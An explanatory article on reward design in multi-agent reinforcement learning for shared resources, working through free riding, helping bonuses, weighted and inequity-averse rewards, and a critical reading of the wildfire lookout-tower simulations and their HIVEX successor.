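# Rewarding agents for helping: selfish and collective incentives in multi-agent resource allocation

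## Shared resources, helping and free riding

Multi-agent resource allocation is the problem of dividing a limited resource, such as fuel, computing time or fire crews, among several decision-makers who each control part of it. There is no central dispatcher. Each decision-maker sees its own situation, and perhaps a little of its neighbours', and either keeps what it holds or sends some of it on. When the decision-makers are computer programs that learn from rewards, the system's designer sets those rewards and so decides how much a program gains by helping another. For example, in *Collaborative Auto-Curricula Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network Communication Layer*, Siedler (2022) simulated wildfire lookout towers that earned a small bonus for answering a neighbour's call for help, at some risk to their own preparedness.

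### How the agents learn, and from what

An agent is a program that observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent discovers by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. Training runs in episodes. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) defines an episode as the stretch from a first time step to either a fixed limit or the achievement of a set objective. An episode's total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. After each episode, the learning algorithm makes actions that preceded high totals more likely. If sending a resource away lowers an agent's total, the agent will send resources less often, however much they help the recipient.

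In multi-agent resource allocation, each agent holds a stock of resources and can send part of it, called a transfer, directly to certain other agents, called its neighbours. An agent's shortfall is the amount by which its need exceeds its stock.

The simplest reward for an agent is egoistic, meaning it depends only on that agent's own outcome. A collective reward depends on the whole group's outcome, and every member receives it. Designers can also keep the egoistic reward and add a helping bonus, which is extra reward for sending resources to another agent. To compare these options, they need a measure defined independently of the reward. They usually use group welfare, the sum of all agents' real outcomes. This sum excludes bonuses because they are only training signals and do not themselves change any agent's real outcome.

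*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) compares reward schemes for multi-agent reinforcement learning in a task where agents travel to collect resources of unequal value. Under a fully collective reward, the agents stopped competing for the same items and the group collected the most, but one agent ended up always fetching the item with the smallest positive reward. Egoistic reward led to a more even spread. This is a toy experiment, but the trade-off follows from the definition of a collective reward, which depends on the group's total and not on which member collects the low-value items.

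### One unit, worth 6 to one agent and 2 to another

Suppose an agent lacks one unit of a resource, and having it would be worth 6 to that agent. Each of its three neighbours can send one unit but would lose 2 by doing so, because it would have less for its own purposes. The agent in need can use only one unit.

| Neighbours that send a unit | Value to the agent in need | Total cost to the senders | Change in group welfare |
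|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

One helper is best, but purely egoistic reward will produce none, because a neighbour scores −2 if it sends a unit and 0 if it keeps it, whatever the other two do. Early in training, a neighbour will sometimes send a unit by chance. Each time, its own total drops by 2 and the 6 is added only to the recipient's total, so training discourages sending. All three neighbours then hoard, meaning that they keep units that would do more good elsewhere in the group.

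Game theorists call this resting point a Nash equilibrium. Each agent has a policy, and no agent can raise its own reward by changing its policy while the others' policies stay the same. In the example, the only Nash equilibrium is for every agent to keep what it has.

A social dilemma is, loosely, a situation where individually sensible behaviour leaves the group worse off than it could be. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) gives two formal definitions. The narrower one requires that the best joint outcome have a higher total than the equilibrium, and that every player stand to gain by abandoning the cooperative plan. The 6-and-2 example technically fails the second condition, because only one neighbour sends anything in its best outcome, so only that neighbour would gain by stopping. The example does meet the broader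 definition, which counts a game as a social dilemma whenever the highest total welfare that any combination of policies can reach exceeds the total welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. The ratio of the first total to the second is the price of anarchy. If the four agents start with outcomes worth 10 in all, the example's ratio is 14 to 10, or 1.4.

Learning programs reportedly end up in the same bad equilibrium that theory predicts for perfectly rational players. Duque and colleagues write that standard reinforcement learning consistently converges to selfish strategies in games of this type. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that agents that learn independently, each from its own observations and its own reward, often end up refusing to cooperate with each other unless somebody changes the rewards or incentives.

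It is still worth checking that there is a dilemma to solve. Duque and colleagues studied InvestESG, a simulation in which companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk and investors decide which companies to fund. InvestESG was introduced as a model of a social dilemma, but at its default settings Duque and colleagues measured a price of anarchy close to 1. The result hardly changed even when they gave investors an incentive strong enough to make profit practically irrelevant. The game became a dilemma once they multiplied the effectiveness of climate spending by 70. The 6-and-2 example has a similar threshold. If the missing unit were worth only 1.5 to the agent in need, and the sender would lose 2 by giving it up, sending it would reduce the total value. The neighbours would then be right to keep their stock, and a bonus for helping could only do harm.

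### Olson's argument and the selective incentive

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gave the best-known account of why groups of people fail to do what would benefit them. He argued that, except in very small groups or where there is coercion or some special device, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". A common goal, once achieved, benefits every member, including those who did nothing towards it, so each member weighs their entire contribution against only a share of the benefit. His argument contradicted the then common assumption that people with a shared interest will band together to pursue it.

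*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) gives a numerical example. A member of a six-person team considers spending 5 extra hours on better documentation, which would save the team 12 hours in total, including 2 hours for that member. The team would gain 7 hours overall, but the member would lose 3, so a self-interested member does not write the documentation. Benefiting from others' help while leaving the work of helping to them is called free riding.

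In the 6-and-2 example a helper gets nothing back, which makes the case harsher than Olson's. It becomes similar to Olson's if different agents are in need at different times. If each of the four agents is in need a quarter of the time and the other three take turns helping, each agent receives 6 in a quarter of the rounds and loses 2 in another quarter, an average gain of 1 per round. If one agent stops helping while the rest continue, its average rises to 1.5 and that of the other three falls to about 0.83. All four agents have the same incentive to stop, and if they all do, each one's average returns to 0.

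The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two outcomes that people commonly call free riding. In the strict sense, free riding means enjoying a good that other members contribute to without contributing oneself. People also use the term when nobody contributes and the good is never produced, which is what happens with purely egoistic learners in the 6-and-2 example. Strict free riding becomes possible there only after a designer has got some agents to help.

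Olson's remedy was what he called a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that treats those who contribute differently from those who do not. The Stanford entry gives the example of a union that offers its members discounted insurance. Every worker in the trade gets the higher wages, but only members get the discount. A helping bonus is a selective incentive because it goes only to the agent that sends the unit. A collective reward is not selective, since it goes equally to the helper and the two idle neighbours. It can encourage helping only by including the recipient's gain in the helper's own reward.

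Later writers found Olson's claim too sweeping. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, sums up a decade of criticism by saying that self-interested people will sometimes contribute and sometimes not, depending on how much they must give up, what the good is worth to them, and how likely it is to arrive without their help. The volunteer's dilemma is a counterexample to Olson's claim. In the version in Dineen, Haque and Bielskas (2021), *Formal Methods for an Iterated Volunteer's Dilemma*, a volunteer scores 0, a player who holds back scores 1 if somebody else volunteers, and everybody scores −10 if nobody does. A player who expects the others to hold back should therefore volunteer out of self-interest. The neighbours in the 6-and-2 example have no such reason to help, because another agent's shortfall does not reduce their own reward. Egoistic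 reward fails so completely there because of this feature of the set-up, more than because of any general law about groups.

### Paying for more help than the group can use

Oliver compares what rewards and punishments cost the party that hands them out. As more people cooperate, rewarding cooperators costs more and punishing non-cooperators costs less. If the reward and the punishment are the same size, rewarding is cheaper when the group needs fewer than half its members to act, such as one helper out of three. Oliver also warns that when every cooperator must be rewarded, the payments can cancel the gain from the collective action if a few contributors are enough and each extra reward is costly.

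In a training program, a bonus is just a number, so giving one uses up no resources. The warning still applies in a different form, because a bonus open to every neighbour can prompt all three to send a unit, and the senders do give up those units. In the last row of the table, the agent in need gains 6 and the senders lose 6 between them, so the group's total is the same as when nobody helped. A designer who looked only at the number of transfers would mistake this for a great success.

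Dineen and colleagues built a penalty for excess donations into their game. Three players start with 100 units each, and a round succeeds if they donate at least 200 in total. In one example round, two players donate everything and the third donates nothing. All three receive 100 back, so the free rider finishes with 200 and the donors with 100 each. In another, two richer players donate 350 between them, and the payment to each player drops to 57. The researchers chose this penalty, so the drop is an assumption of their model rather than a finding about how agents behave. In the 6-and-2 example, the waste occurs without an added penalty because the second unit is useless.

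### Neighbours who wait and recipients who stop preparing

Free riding among potential helpers, where each neighbour leaves the sending to the other two, is the more familiar problem. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) analyses a two-player game that treats both players identically but has lopsided equilibria, in which one player works and the other does much less while enjoying nearly all the benefit. Agents trained in the ordinary way tended to learn these equilibria and then did badly with unfamiliar partners, as one would expect of agents that had succeeded only because somebody else did the work.

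Agents can still free ride under collective reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods for teams of language-model agents, lists the "lazy agent" among the recurring failures. This is a team member that contributes almost nothing under a shared reward but receives equal credit. Older multi-agent systems had the same problem.

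But an idle agent is not necessarily free riding. When one neighbour in the 6-and-2 example reliably sends its unit, the group is better off if the other two keep theirs. Idleness is a problem when all three wait or, if the designer cares about fairness, when the same neighbour gives up its unit every time.

The agent in need can also free ride, by neglecting its own supply because it expects help. The economist James Buchanan described this in the 1970s as the Samaritan's dilemma, and *The Political Economy of Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma* argues that the dilemma follows from his general account of cooperation and free riding. In Glazer and Kondo's (2012) model, people may give money to a poorer person. The prospect of aid can lead that person to make little effort to earn, and total welfare can end up lower than if nobody had been altruistic.

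A small change to the example reproduces the result. Suppose the agent in need could have secured its own unit beforehand by giving up 1 from its score. If it expects no help, it does so, and the group gains 6 minus 1, or 5. If it expects a neighbour to send a unit, it does not, and it scores 6 instead of 5. The neighbour loses 2, so the group gains only 4. Reliable help therefore leaves the group worse off by 1, or by 5 if all three neighbours respond. A real system has this weakness only if its agents can prevent their own shortfalls. An agent that spends its stock early in every episode certainly can, though a tower in the path of a sudden fire perhaps cannot.

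A helping bonus gives neighbours a reason to help instead of waiting for one another to do it. But as help becomes more dependable, a recipient loses less by running down its own stock, so it has less reason to conserve it.

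## The wildfire lookout towers: a bonus for answering calls for help

In 2022 Siedler built a helping bonus into a simulation of wildfire defence. The imagined system is a network of unmanned lookout towers in remote forest, where some areas have poor mobile coverage and satellites detect fires only once they are large. Each tower has cameras, weather sensors and a small computer, and communicates by low-power radio with other towers up to 15 kilometres away. An agent at each tower decides where to place a stock of firefighting resources before a fire arrives.

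Siedler's main interest was cooperation rather than forestry. In the communication system that the simulation builds on, agents had rarely chosen to communicate and had gained little when they did. Siedler wanted a task where an agent could significantly help its neighbours while risking a poor result for itself.

### Nine towers and their resources

The towers stand in a fixed three-by-three grid on computer-generated terrain. Each tower's neighbours are the three towers nearest to it. Each tower has an agent that starts with a reserve of 1.0, which it can place in steps of 0.1 on its own tower or a neighbouring one. Once the reserve is empty, the agent has to take back some of what it has placed, 0.1 at a time, before it can place it elsewhere.

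An episode lasts 500 time steps. At the start, a fire breaks out at the spot with the least cloud, the highest temperature and the lowest humidity. Each tree burns for ten time steps, and the fire can spread from it to trees up to ten metres away. Five conditions each add 20 percentage points to the chance of spreading: the next tree is downwind, it is on higher ground, the temperature there is above 21°C, the humidity there is above 50 per cent, and the sky is clear. The humidity condition looks like a mistake, since damp air normally slows a fire. None of these rules involves resources, so an agent can prepare a tower for a fire but cannot slow the fire.

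Each agent observes the nearest fire visible from its tower, the local weather and the tower's level of preparation. It also receives the same readings from its neighbours. Higher mountains block more of a tower's view, so on rugged terrain an agent depends more on what its neighbours can see. The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how much a single update can change the policy.

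### How a call for help works

Calling for help is one of the actions an agent can choose, alongside placing and recalling resources. A call takes three time steps:

1. An agent sends a call to all its neighbours.
2. One time step later, the neighbours receive it. A neighbour that receives several calls has to choose which to answer, if any.
3. One time step after that, a neighbour that has resources available can place some on the caller's tower.

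For each call, only the first neighbour to send resources that help the caller earns a small bonus. All the neighbours hear the call at the same moment, so two could still send resources at once, and only one would collect the bonus.

### What an agent earns by sending

The bonus is an addition to a reward that already pays for helping. For any resources it has placed, an agent earns the amount multiplied by a score for the tower where they stand. Siedler calls this score the tower's performance, but it really measures how useful preparation is at that tower at that moment. Siedler (2025), in *HIVEX*, a later set of simulations that includes a new version of the towers, gives the calculation in full. Let d be the distance to the nearest fire as a fraction of a threshold distance. If the fire is approaching, x = 0.5 − 0.5d. Otherwise, x = 0.5 + 0.5d. The score is then

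1 / √(1 + (1000x / 270)⁵).

An approaching fire gives a score of almost exactly 1 at the threshold distance, 0.77 at half that distance, and 0.21 when it reaches the tower. A fire moving away gives 0.08 at half the threshold distance and 0.04 at the full distance. An agent therefore earns most by having resources in place before the fire gets close.

In an example from the 2022 paper, an agent puts 0.5 on its own tower, which has no fire nearby, and 0.5 on a neighbour's tower, which a fire is approaching. The agent earns 0.5 times the neighbour's score and nothing for the half on its own tower. If the neighbour's fire has covered half of the threshold distance, the agent earns 0.39 per time step.

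Siedler counts this reward as egoistic because the individual agent collects it. But it works like a bonus for helping, since an agent can earn it only by sending something to another tower, and the amount grows with the size of the transfer and the urgency of the recipient's need. In the 6-and-2 example, a purely egoistic neighbour lost 2 by helping and got nothing back, whereas a tower agent with no fire nearby gains by helping even without a separate bonus for answering the call.

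The risk is that a fire turns towards the helper's own tower while half of its resources are still on the neighbour's. If that fire is at the threshold distance, where the score is 1, the helper earns 0.5 from the resources at home and 0.39 from those on loan. That makes 0.89 per time step, compared with 1.0 if everything were at home. If the neighbour's fire has meanwhile turned away, the loaned half earns only about 0.04, and the helper's total drops to 0.54. Recalling the loan at 0.1 per time step would take five of the 500 steps, so a mistaken transfer loses the helper fairly little reward.

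Every agent also receives a collective reward equal to the average score of all nine towers.

### What the 2022 results can and cannot show

Siedler compared four set-ups. In the first, each tower follows a fixed rule of keeping all its resources. In the second, a single learning agent controls all nine towers, so it has nobody to call for help and cannot earn the bonus. The other two use nine agents that can call for help and earn bonuses, with one set-up trained on a single terrain and the other on a new terrain in every episode. With changing terrain, the difficulty increased each time the agents' average reward passed a threshold, from 900 for the first level to 1,300 for the last. The table gives the mean reward of each set-up on the single fixed terrain.

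| Set-up | Mean reward on the fixed terrain |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 122.3 ± 46.7 |
| One controller for all towers | 1,073.1 ± 457.3 |
| Nine agents, trained on the fixed terrain | 995.5 ± 172.2 |
| Nine agents, trained on changing terrain | 967.5 ± 164.2 |

The nine agents earned about eight times as much as the keep-everything rule. On the fixed terrain, the single controller's mean was 78 points higher than theirs, but its results varied so much that the two are best treated as equal. This does not support the statement in Siedler's summary that the nine agents outperformed the single controller.

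Siedler's claim rests on results from terrain that the agents had not seen before. The nine agents with varied training had the highest mean reward there, 876.1. But the single controller was only ever trained on one terrain, so the difference could come from the varied training and have little to do with the number of agents. Siedler also found that all the set-ups trained on one terrain did poorly on new ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

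The single controller also took longer to train, at 787,000 seconds (about nine days) compared with 132,000 and 128,000 seconds for the nine-agent versions. That is roughly six times as long, although the figure in the text is "almost 10 times". Even the factor of six may compare training runs of different lengths. The results table gives all the times for 50 million steps, but the appendix lists limits of 50 million steps for the single controller, 5 million for the nine agents on one terrain and 100 million for the nine agents on changing terrain.

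The comparison is weak evidence for the bonus because the nine agents differ from the keep-everything rule in almost every respect. They learn, can move resources, receive their neighbours' readings, can call for help, and earn rewards for resources on threatened towers. Any of these differences could explain a large part of the eightfold gap. The bonuses also count towards the nine agents' reward, so some of their score may be the bonus itself.

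Training the same nine agents with the same calls but a bonus of zero would test the bonus's effect, but the main text reports no such run. Siedler refers to charts in the appendix for how communication raised rewards and performance. But comparing agents that communicate with agents that don't could not isolate the effect of the bonus, because the two groups would differ in what they know as well as in what they earn for helping.

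### Three suggestions that Siedler left untested

Siedler ends the paper with three ideas for further work. One is to define neighbourhoods by the number of links between towers and to weight messages from distant towers differently from those sent by nearby ones.

Another option is to drop the helping bonus and instead weight rewards slightly higher for actions that benefit the agent itself first. This makes some sense in a scheme that already rewards transfers. If two neighbouring towers face equally urgent fires, an agent earns the same reward for using its resource at either tower, and moving the resource achieves nothing. A helping bonus would make the agent favour moving it anyway. With a slightly higher weight on its own tower, the agent would favour leaving the resource where it is, but could still send help when the neighbour's need is clearly greater.

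The last idea is to cap the support one tower can receive. The tower in the centre is among the three nearest neighbours of all eight others, so it could end up with their full support, as Siedler notes. That might bring high egoistic rewards for a while without benefiting the group.

### HIVEX replaces the bonus with weights

Wildfire Resource Management, one of five simulations of ecological problems in HIVEX, is a direct successor to the 2022 towers. It keeps the nine towers, the three neighbours, the 1.0 of resources and the 500 time steps. In Siedler's specification, however, an agent's only actions are to add or remove resources at its own tower and at each neighbour's tower. There is no call for help, so there is no bonus for being the first to answer one.

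The designer can vary the weights on the reward for resources on the agent's own tower, the reward for resources it has placed on neighbours' towers, and a collective reward. In the main task, all three weights are 1. The "Keep All" variant raises the weight on the agent's own tower to 10, and "Distribute All" raises the weight on neighbours' towers to 10. Keep All is a much stronger version of the 2022 idea that an agent's own benefit might count slightly more.

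The project has published trained agents with their test results for many combinations of task and terrain level. The pages identify the tasks only by number, and the paper orders the tasks in two different ways. Its table of weights lists the main task, then Keep All, then Distribute All, but a comment in its configuration file numbers the main task 0, Distribute All 1 and Keep All 2. Task 1 must be Keep All, because on terrain level 3 the HIVEX agents trained on it earned 235.6 from their own towers and only 2.6 from their neighbours'. The comment therefore swaps the two variants.

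These are the published figures for terrain level 3, rounded to one decimal place:

| Variant | Weights (own, neighbours, collective) | Reward from own tower | Reward from neighbours' towers | Collective performance | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | 1, 1, 1 | 3.6 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 126.4 |
| Keep All | 10, 1, 1 | 235.6 | 2.6 | 54.3 | 294.2 |
| Distribute All | 1, 10, 1 | 0.1 | 744.6 | 56.5 | 847.9 |

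The total rewards are not comparable, because most of the difference between them comes from the factor of 10. The two middle columns are more informative. The agents responded strongly to the weights and put their resources where the reward was higher.

### Equal weights that favour sending

The main task gives an agent's own tower and its neighbours' towers the same weight, but on level 3, HIVEX agents earned 16 times as much reward from their neighbours' towers as from their own. On other terrain levels, the ratio in the HIVEX results ranged from about 15 to 1 on level 9 to about 160 to 1 on level 8.

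The two variants help explain this. With the factor of 10 divided out, agents that kept nearly everything earned 23.6 from their own towers on level 3. In the HIVEX results for Distribute All, agents that sent nearly everything away earned 74.5 from their neighbours' towers on the same basis. Sending therefore earned about three times as much as keeping, before any weights. This is probably because each agent has one tower but three neighbours. A fire is more often near one of the neighbours than near the agent, and the agent can send its resources to whichever neighbour is most at risk. On this terrain, an own-tower weight of about 3 would have made the two policies' rewards roughly equal.

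### A collective reward that the agents cannot change

The collective reward in HIVEX has a more basic problem, because the printed formula gives the same value whatever the agents do with their resources. Siedler describes the reward as reflecting the performance of all the towers. The formula squares the nine towers' scores, averages the squares and takes the square root. (It then subtracts the result from 1, and subtracts that difference from 1, which changes nothing for scores between 0 and 1.) The scores depend only on how far away the nearest fire is and whether it is approaching, and no agent can alter either.

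Suppose a fire gives one tower a score of 0.77 and the other eight towers score 0. The collective reward is then about 0.26. A neighbour that has 0.5 to spare and no fire nearby earns nothing by keeping it and 0.39 by sending it. Adding the collective reward raises those figures to 0.26 and 0.65. The difference is still 0.39, so the collective reward gives the agent no extra reason to help and only adds noise during training.

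At least one of the formulas printed in HIVEX clearly differs from the program that was run. The reward for helping neighbours is printed as a plain sum of the neighbours' scores, with no term for the amount sent. If that were right, agents in the main task and in Keep All would have earned similar sums from their neighbours' towers, since the weight is 1 in both, but they earned 57.9 in the main task and 2.6 in Keep All. The program must take the amount into account, as Siedler describes in words. The formula for the agent's own tower is probably misprinted too. It multiplies by the agent's own contribution twice and never uses the total resources on the tower, which the definitions above it include.

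For the collective reward, though, the results agree with the printed formula. The Keep All and Distribute All agents put their resources in almost opposite places, yet HIVEX reports similar collective performance for them on level 3, at 54.3 and 56.5, with a variation of more than 20 either way. On level 5 the order was reversed, with 52.4 for Keep All and 46.7 for Distribute All. On level 6 the main task scored 46.8 and Keep All scored 45.9. Terrain made more difference than the choice of task. In the main task alone, collective performance went from 44.7 on level 7 to 61.6 on level 8.

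The 2022 simulation seems to have had the same fault. Siedler defined its collective reward as the towers' average performance and calculated performance from the distance to the fire. Unless the program differed from its description, the agents' only incentives to help were the reward for resources on threatened towers and the small bonus.

The fault also makes it hard to tell which policy was best for the group. In the main task on level 3, collective performance made up 46 per cent of the total reward, and the agents had no influence over it. A better rough measure is the combined reward from an agent's own tower and its neighbours' towers, again without the factor of 10, which estimates how much of the agents' resources were where a fire was approaching. It was 26 for Keep All, 61 for the main task and 75 for Distribute All.

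By that measure, sending resources was far better than keeping them. But the measure counts every unit on a threatened tower in full, even if all nine agents send everything to the same tower. In the 6-and-2 example, the second unit was useless. If extra fire crews can be similarly useless, Distribute All could score highest and still leave other towers badly exposed.

The simulation also makes helping look less risky than it would be in a real forest. Siedler acknowledges that its fires spread much faster than real ones and that resources move too quickly for towers in such remote areas. A simulated helper can have its resources back within a few time steps, while a real crew that has driven to the next valley might need hours to return. The tower that sent it would be unprepared until then.

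## Setting the weight on an agent's own benefit

The weights in HIVEX apply to the places where an agent puts its resources. A designer can instead weight the outcomes themselves, so that an agent's reward rises whenever another agent ends up better off. The simplest formula is

reward = own outcome + w × (sum of the other agents' outcomes).

With w = 0 the reward is egoistic, and with w = 1 it is fully collective because every agent receives the group's total. In between, an agent's own outcome counts 1/w times as much as any other agent's. This ratio, the own-benefit weight, is 2 at w = 0.5.

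In the 6-and-2 example, a neighbour that sends its unit loses 2 and adds 6 to another agent's outcome, so its reward changes by 6w − 2. Helping therefore increases its reward when w exceeds 1/3. More generally, helping increases an agent's reward when w is greater than the helper's loss divided by the other agent's gain.

If the weight is too low, agents refuse some transfers that would raise group welfare. At w = 0.5, an agent that would lose 2 helps only if the recipient gains more than 4, so it refuses a transfer that would give the recipient 3 and raise group welfare by 1. At w = 1, an agent gains from every transfer that raises group welfare and loses from every transfer that lowers it. Above 1, agents also gain from some transfers that lower group welfare. At w = 1.5, for example, an agent would give up 2 so that another could gain 1.5.

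The formula also discourages sending a useless second unit. Once one neighbour has sent a unit, a second sender would lose 2 and add nothing to anyone's outcome, so its reward would fall by 2 whatever the value of w. A bonus for every transfer would also go to the second sender.

Even w = 1, which looks best so far, doesn't settle which neighbour should send. Suppose all three decide at the same moment and follow the same policy. At w = 1, the equilibrium is for each to send with a probability of 42 per cent, at which sending and keeping earn the same on average. Nobody sends in 19 per cent of rounds, two or three send in 38 per cent, and the group gains 2.3 on average instead of 4. At w = 0.5 it gains only 1.6. The group does better if one neighbour always sends and the others never do, but then the same agent bears the loss every time.

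### Why a share of the benefit may be too small

Some designers divide a team's result among its members instead of giving each member the full result. An agent then helps only if its share of the benefit exceeds its private cost. In the 6-and-2 example, with equal shares, the neighbour would help in a group of two, where its share is 3 and its cost is 2, but not in a group of four, where its share is only 1.5.

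This problem arises only if the helper bears its loss alone. If the designer averages all the outcomes, including the helper's loss, the average rises by (6 − 2)/4 = 1 and the helper gains. The result is the same as for w = 1, on a smaller scale. A designer who shares a team result should check whether it includes what helpers give up. For example, a fire service that rewards every tower for the number of fires put out, but ignores the fuel each one used, leaves each tower to bear the loss of its own fuel.

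Unequal shares do not solve the problem either. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) considered teams whose members choose how hard to work, bear the cost of their own effort and can observe only the team's total output. Effort is efficient when it maximizes output minus the members' total costs. Holmstrom proved that efficient effort cannot be an equilibrium under any rule that always divides exactly the team's output among its members.

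In a team of two, for example, suppose each agent can make an effort that costs it 2 and adds 3 to output. If both do so, output is 6 and costs are 4, so the pair is better off by 2. To keep an agent from shirking, the payment rule must cut its pay by at least 2 when output drops from 6 to 3. But nobody can tell which agent shirked, so the rule has to cut both agents' pay, by at least 4 in total. A rule that pays out exactly what the team produces can cut total pay by only 3, because output has fallen by only 3.

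*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's theorem, presents the general argument using small changes in effort. At the efficient level, a little more effort costs a member as much as it adds to output. To choose that level, each member would have to receive 100 per cent of the extra output, but the members' shares can add up to only 100 per cent. Border points out that this quick version rules out only smooth sharing rules. The full proof also rules out sharing rules with sudden jumps in pay, using the fact that the team cannot identify the shirker.

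The solution is to let the payments add up to less than the output. In the team of two, an outsider could pay each agent 2.5 if output reaches 6 and nothing otherwise. If one agent works, the other gains 0.5 by working and 0 by shirking. The outsider keeps 1 when both work and all 3 when one shirks. However, an agent that expects the other to shirk would lose 2 by working, so it is also an equilibrium for both to shirk. Holmstrom concluded that running schemes whose payments do not add up to the output is a proper role for someone outside the team, and that this gives firms with partly separate owners and workers an advantage over partnerships.

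The designer of a training program is an outsider too, and since training rewards are only numbers, setting w = 1 for four agents can give them a total reward of four times what the group produced. Holmstrom's limit applies again only if the rewards are real, such as money or computing credits that the group has to earn, and effort is hidden. A transfer is usually visible, and a system that knows who sent the unit can give that neighbour 3 of the 6 and leave the rest to the recipient, so that both gain.

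### Social value orientation and inequity aversion

Two other formulas come from research on how people weigh each other's interests. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use both.

Social value orientation expresses the trade-off as an angle. An agent's own outcome counts in proportion to the cosine of the angle, and the average outcome of the others in proportion to the sine. An angle of 0 is purely selfish, and 45 degrees gives the two equal weight. (Mohamed and colleagues add this term to the agent's ordinary reward, so their agents are somewhat more selfish than the angle suggests.)

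At 45 degrees, an agent gives equal weight to its own reward and the average reward of the others, so the weight on any one of them shrinks as the group grows. When one of three other agents gains 6, their average rises by only 2. A neighbour at 45 degrees in the 6-and-2 example is therefore indifferent between sending and keeping, just as it is at w = 1/3. In a group of 101 agents, 45 degrees corresponds to w = 1/100, and an agent would give up 2 only if the recipient gained more than 200. A designer who copies an angle from a small group to a large one unintentionally makes the agents much more selfish.

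The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed inequity aversion, which penalises differences in reward between agents. An agent loses reward in proportion to how far it is behind each of the others, with weight α, and how far it is ahead of them, with weight β. Both penalties are averaged over the other agents. Because rewards in a game arrive at different moments, learning agents usually compare running totals in which older rewards count for less.

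Suppose the three neighbours in the 6-and-2 example have 10 each and the agent in need has 0. A neighbour that sends its unit drops to 8 and lifts the recipient to 6. Its lead over the recipient shrinks from 10 to 2, but it falls 2 behind each of the other two neighbours. Its reward changes by −2 + 8β/3 − 4α/3, so the neighbour helps only if β is above 0.75 when α = 0, or above 1 when α = 0.5.

If the agent in need also starts with 10, the unit is still worth 6 to it, and sending the unit would still raise group welfare by 4. But the sender would end up with 8, behind one agent with 16 and two with 10, so no choice of weights makes it help. Inequity aversion therefore suits a designer who wants to help the worst-off agents, but it doesn't reliably direct resources to where they do the most good.

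An agent can also reduce inequality by lowering others' rewards. In Commons Harvest, a simulated game, agents eat apples that grow back only if enough are left nearby. An agent can also fire a beam that lowers its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50. When Mohamed and colleagues gave seven agents inequity aversion based on each other's true rewards, the group's total reward averaged −1,935. The agents fired at one another or almost stopped harvesting.

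### Higher totals, less evenly shared

Much of the evidence on these formulas comes from another game, Cleanup. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Apples grow only while a river is clean enough, and agents earn nothing for cleaning it. An agent that cleans gives up apples so that others can eat, much as a neighbour in the 6-and-2 example gives up its unit.

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) mainly studied rewarding agents for influencing each other's actions. For comparison, they also trained groups of five agents with the weighted formula above and searched for the best w between 0 and 2. The best value was 0.85 in both Cleanup and Harvest, a game of restraint like Commons Harvest. This is equivalent to weighting an agent's own benefit by about 1.2, which happens to be similar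 to Siedler's untested suggestion of counting it slightly more. Because the search was random, it probably wasn't precise enough to distinguish 0.85 from 1.

The groups collected more in total than egoistic agents but shared it extremely unequally. Jaques and colleagues found no Cleanup solution anywhere in their search with a total above 20 in which every agent finished above zero. Some agents never received any reward of their own.

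In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues found that the group's total reward sometimes rose when one agent failed to learn and collected nothing, because fewer agents were left to exhaust the apples. They excluded these runs from their main results, but a designer who ranked runs by total reward alone would have picked them.

The collecting task in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, where collective reward raised both the total and inequality, shows the same conflict in a simpler setting. Its software, MARLKIT, lets a researcher change the reward and leave everything else the same. Resources were worth 0, 3, 5 or 30, and travelling to one cost at most 1.5, so the agents had good reason to compete for the few worth 30. The experiment compared four reward functions over ten runs each. One mixed an agent's own reward with that of the worst-off agent. It gave much the same result as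 egoistic reward, with a low total and a fairly even spread, because competition had already evened out the rewards. A penalty for requesting too many resources gave results between egoistic and collective reward, with two agents competing for the best resource while the third took the second best.

The weighted formula can produce unequal results even when it works as intended, because the total can be high however unevenly the agents share it. The inequality hardly matters if the agents are parts of one machine, but it matters a great deal if they belong to different owners or if each tower protects a different village.

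Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) measured how evenly agents divided both rewards and work in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. They trained pairs of agents on a hard version of Cleanup in which half of all attempts to clean fail. In the table, an equality score of 1 means the two agents received equal rewards or did equal amounts of cleaning, and 0 means one agent received all the rewards or did all the cleaning.

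| Reward | Total reward per time step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Team average | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Altruism with fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Switching from egoistic reward to the team average raised the total by half. It also left one agent with nearly all the apples while the other cleaned.

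### Lazy agents

The last row of the table is puzzling because agents rewarded for both altruism and fairness collected 72 per cent more than agents rewarded with the team average. The team average depends only on the total collected, so in theory no other reward should produce a higher total. The agents with the team reward must have failed to learn behaviour that would have raised their own reward.

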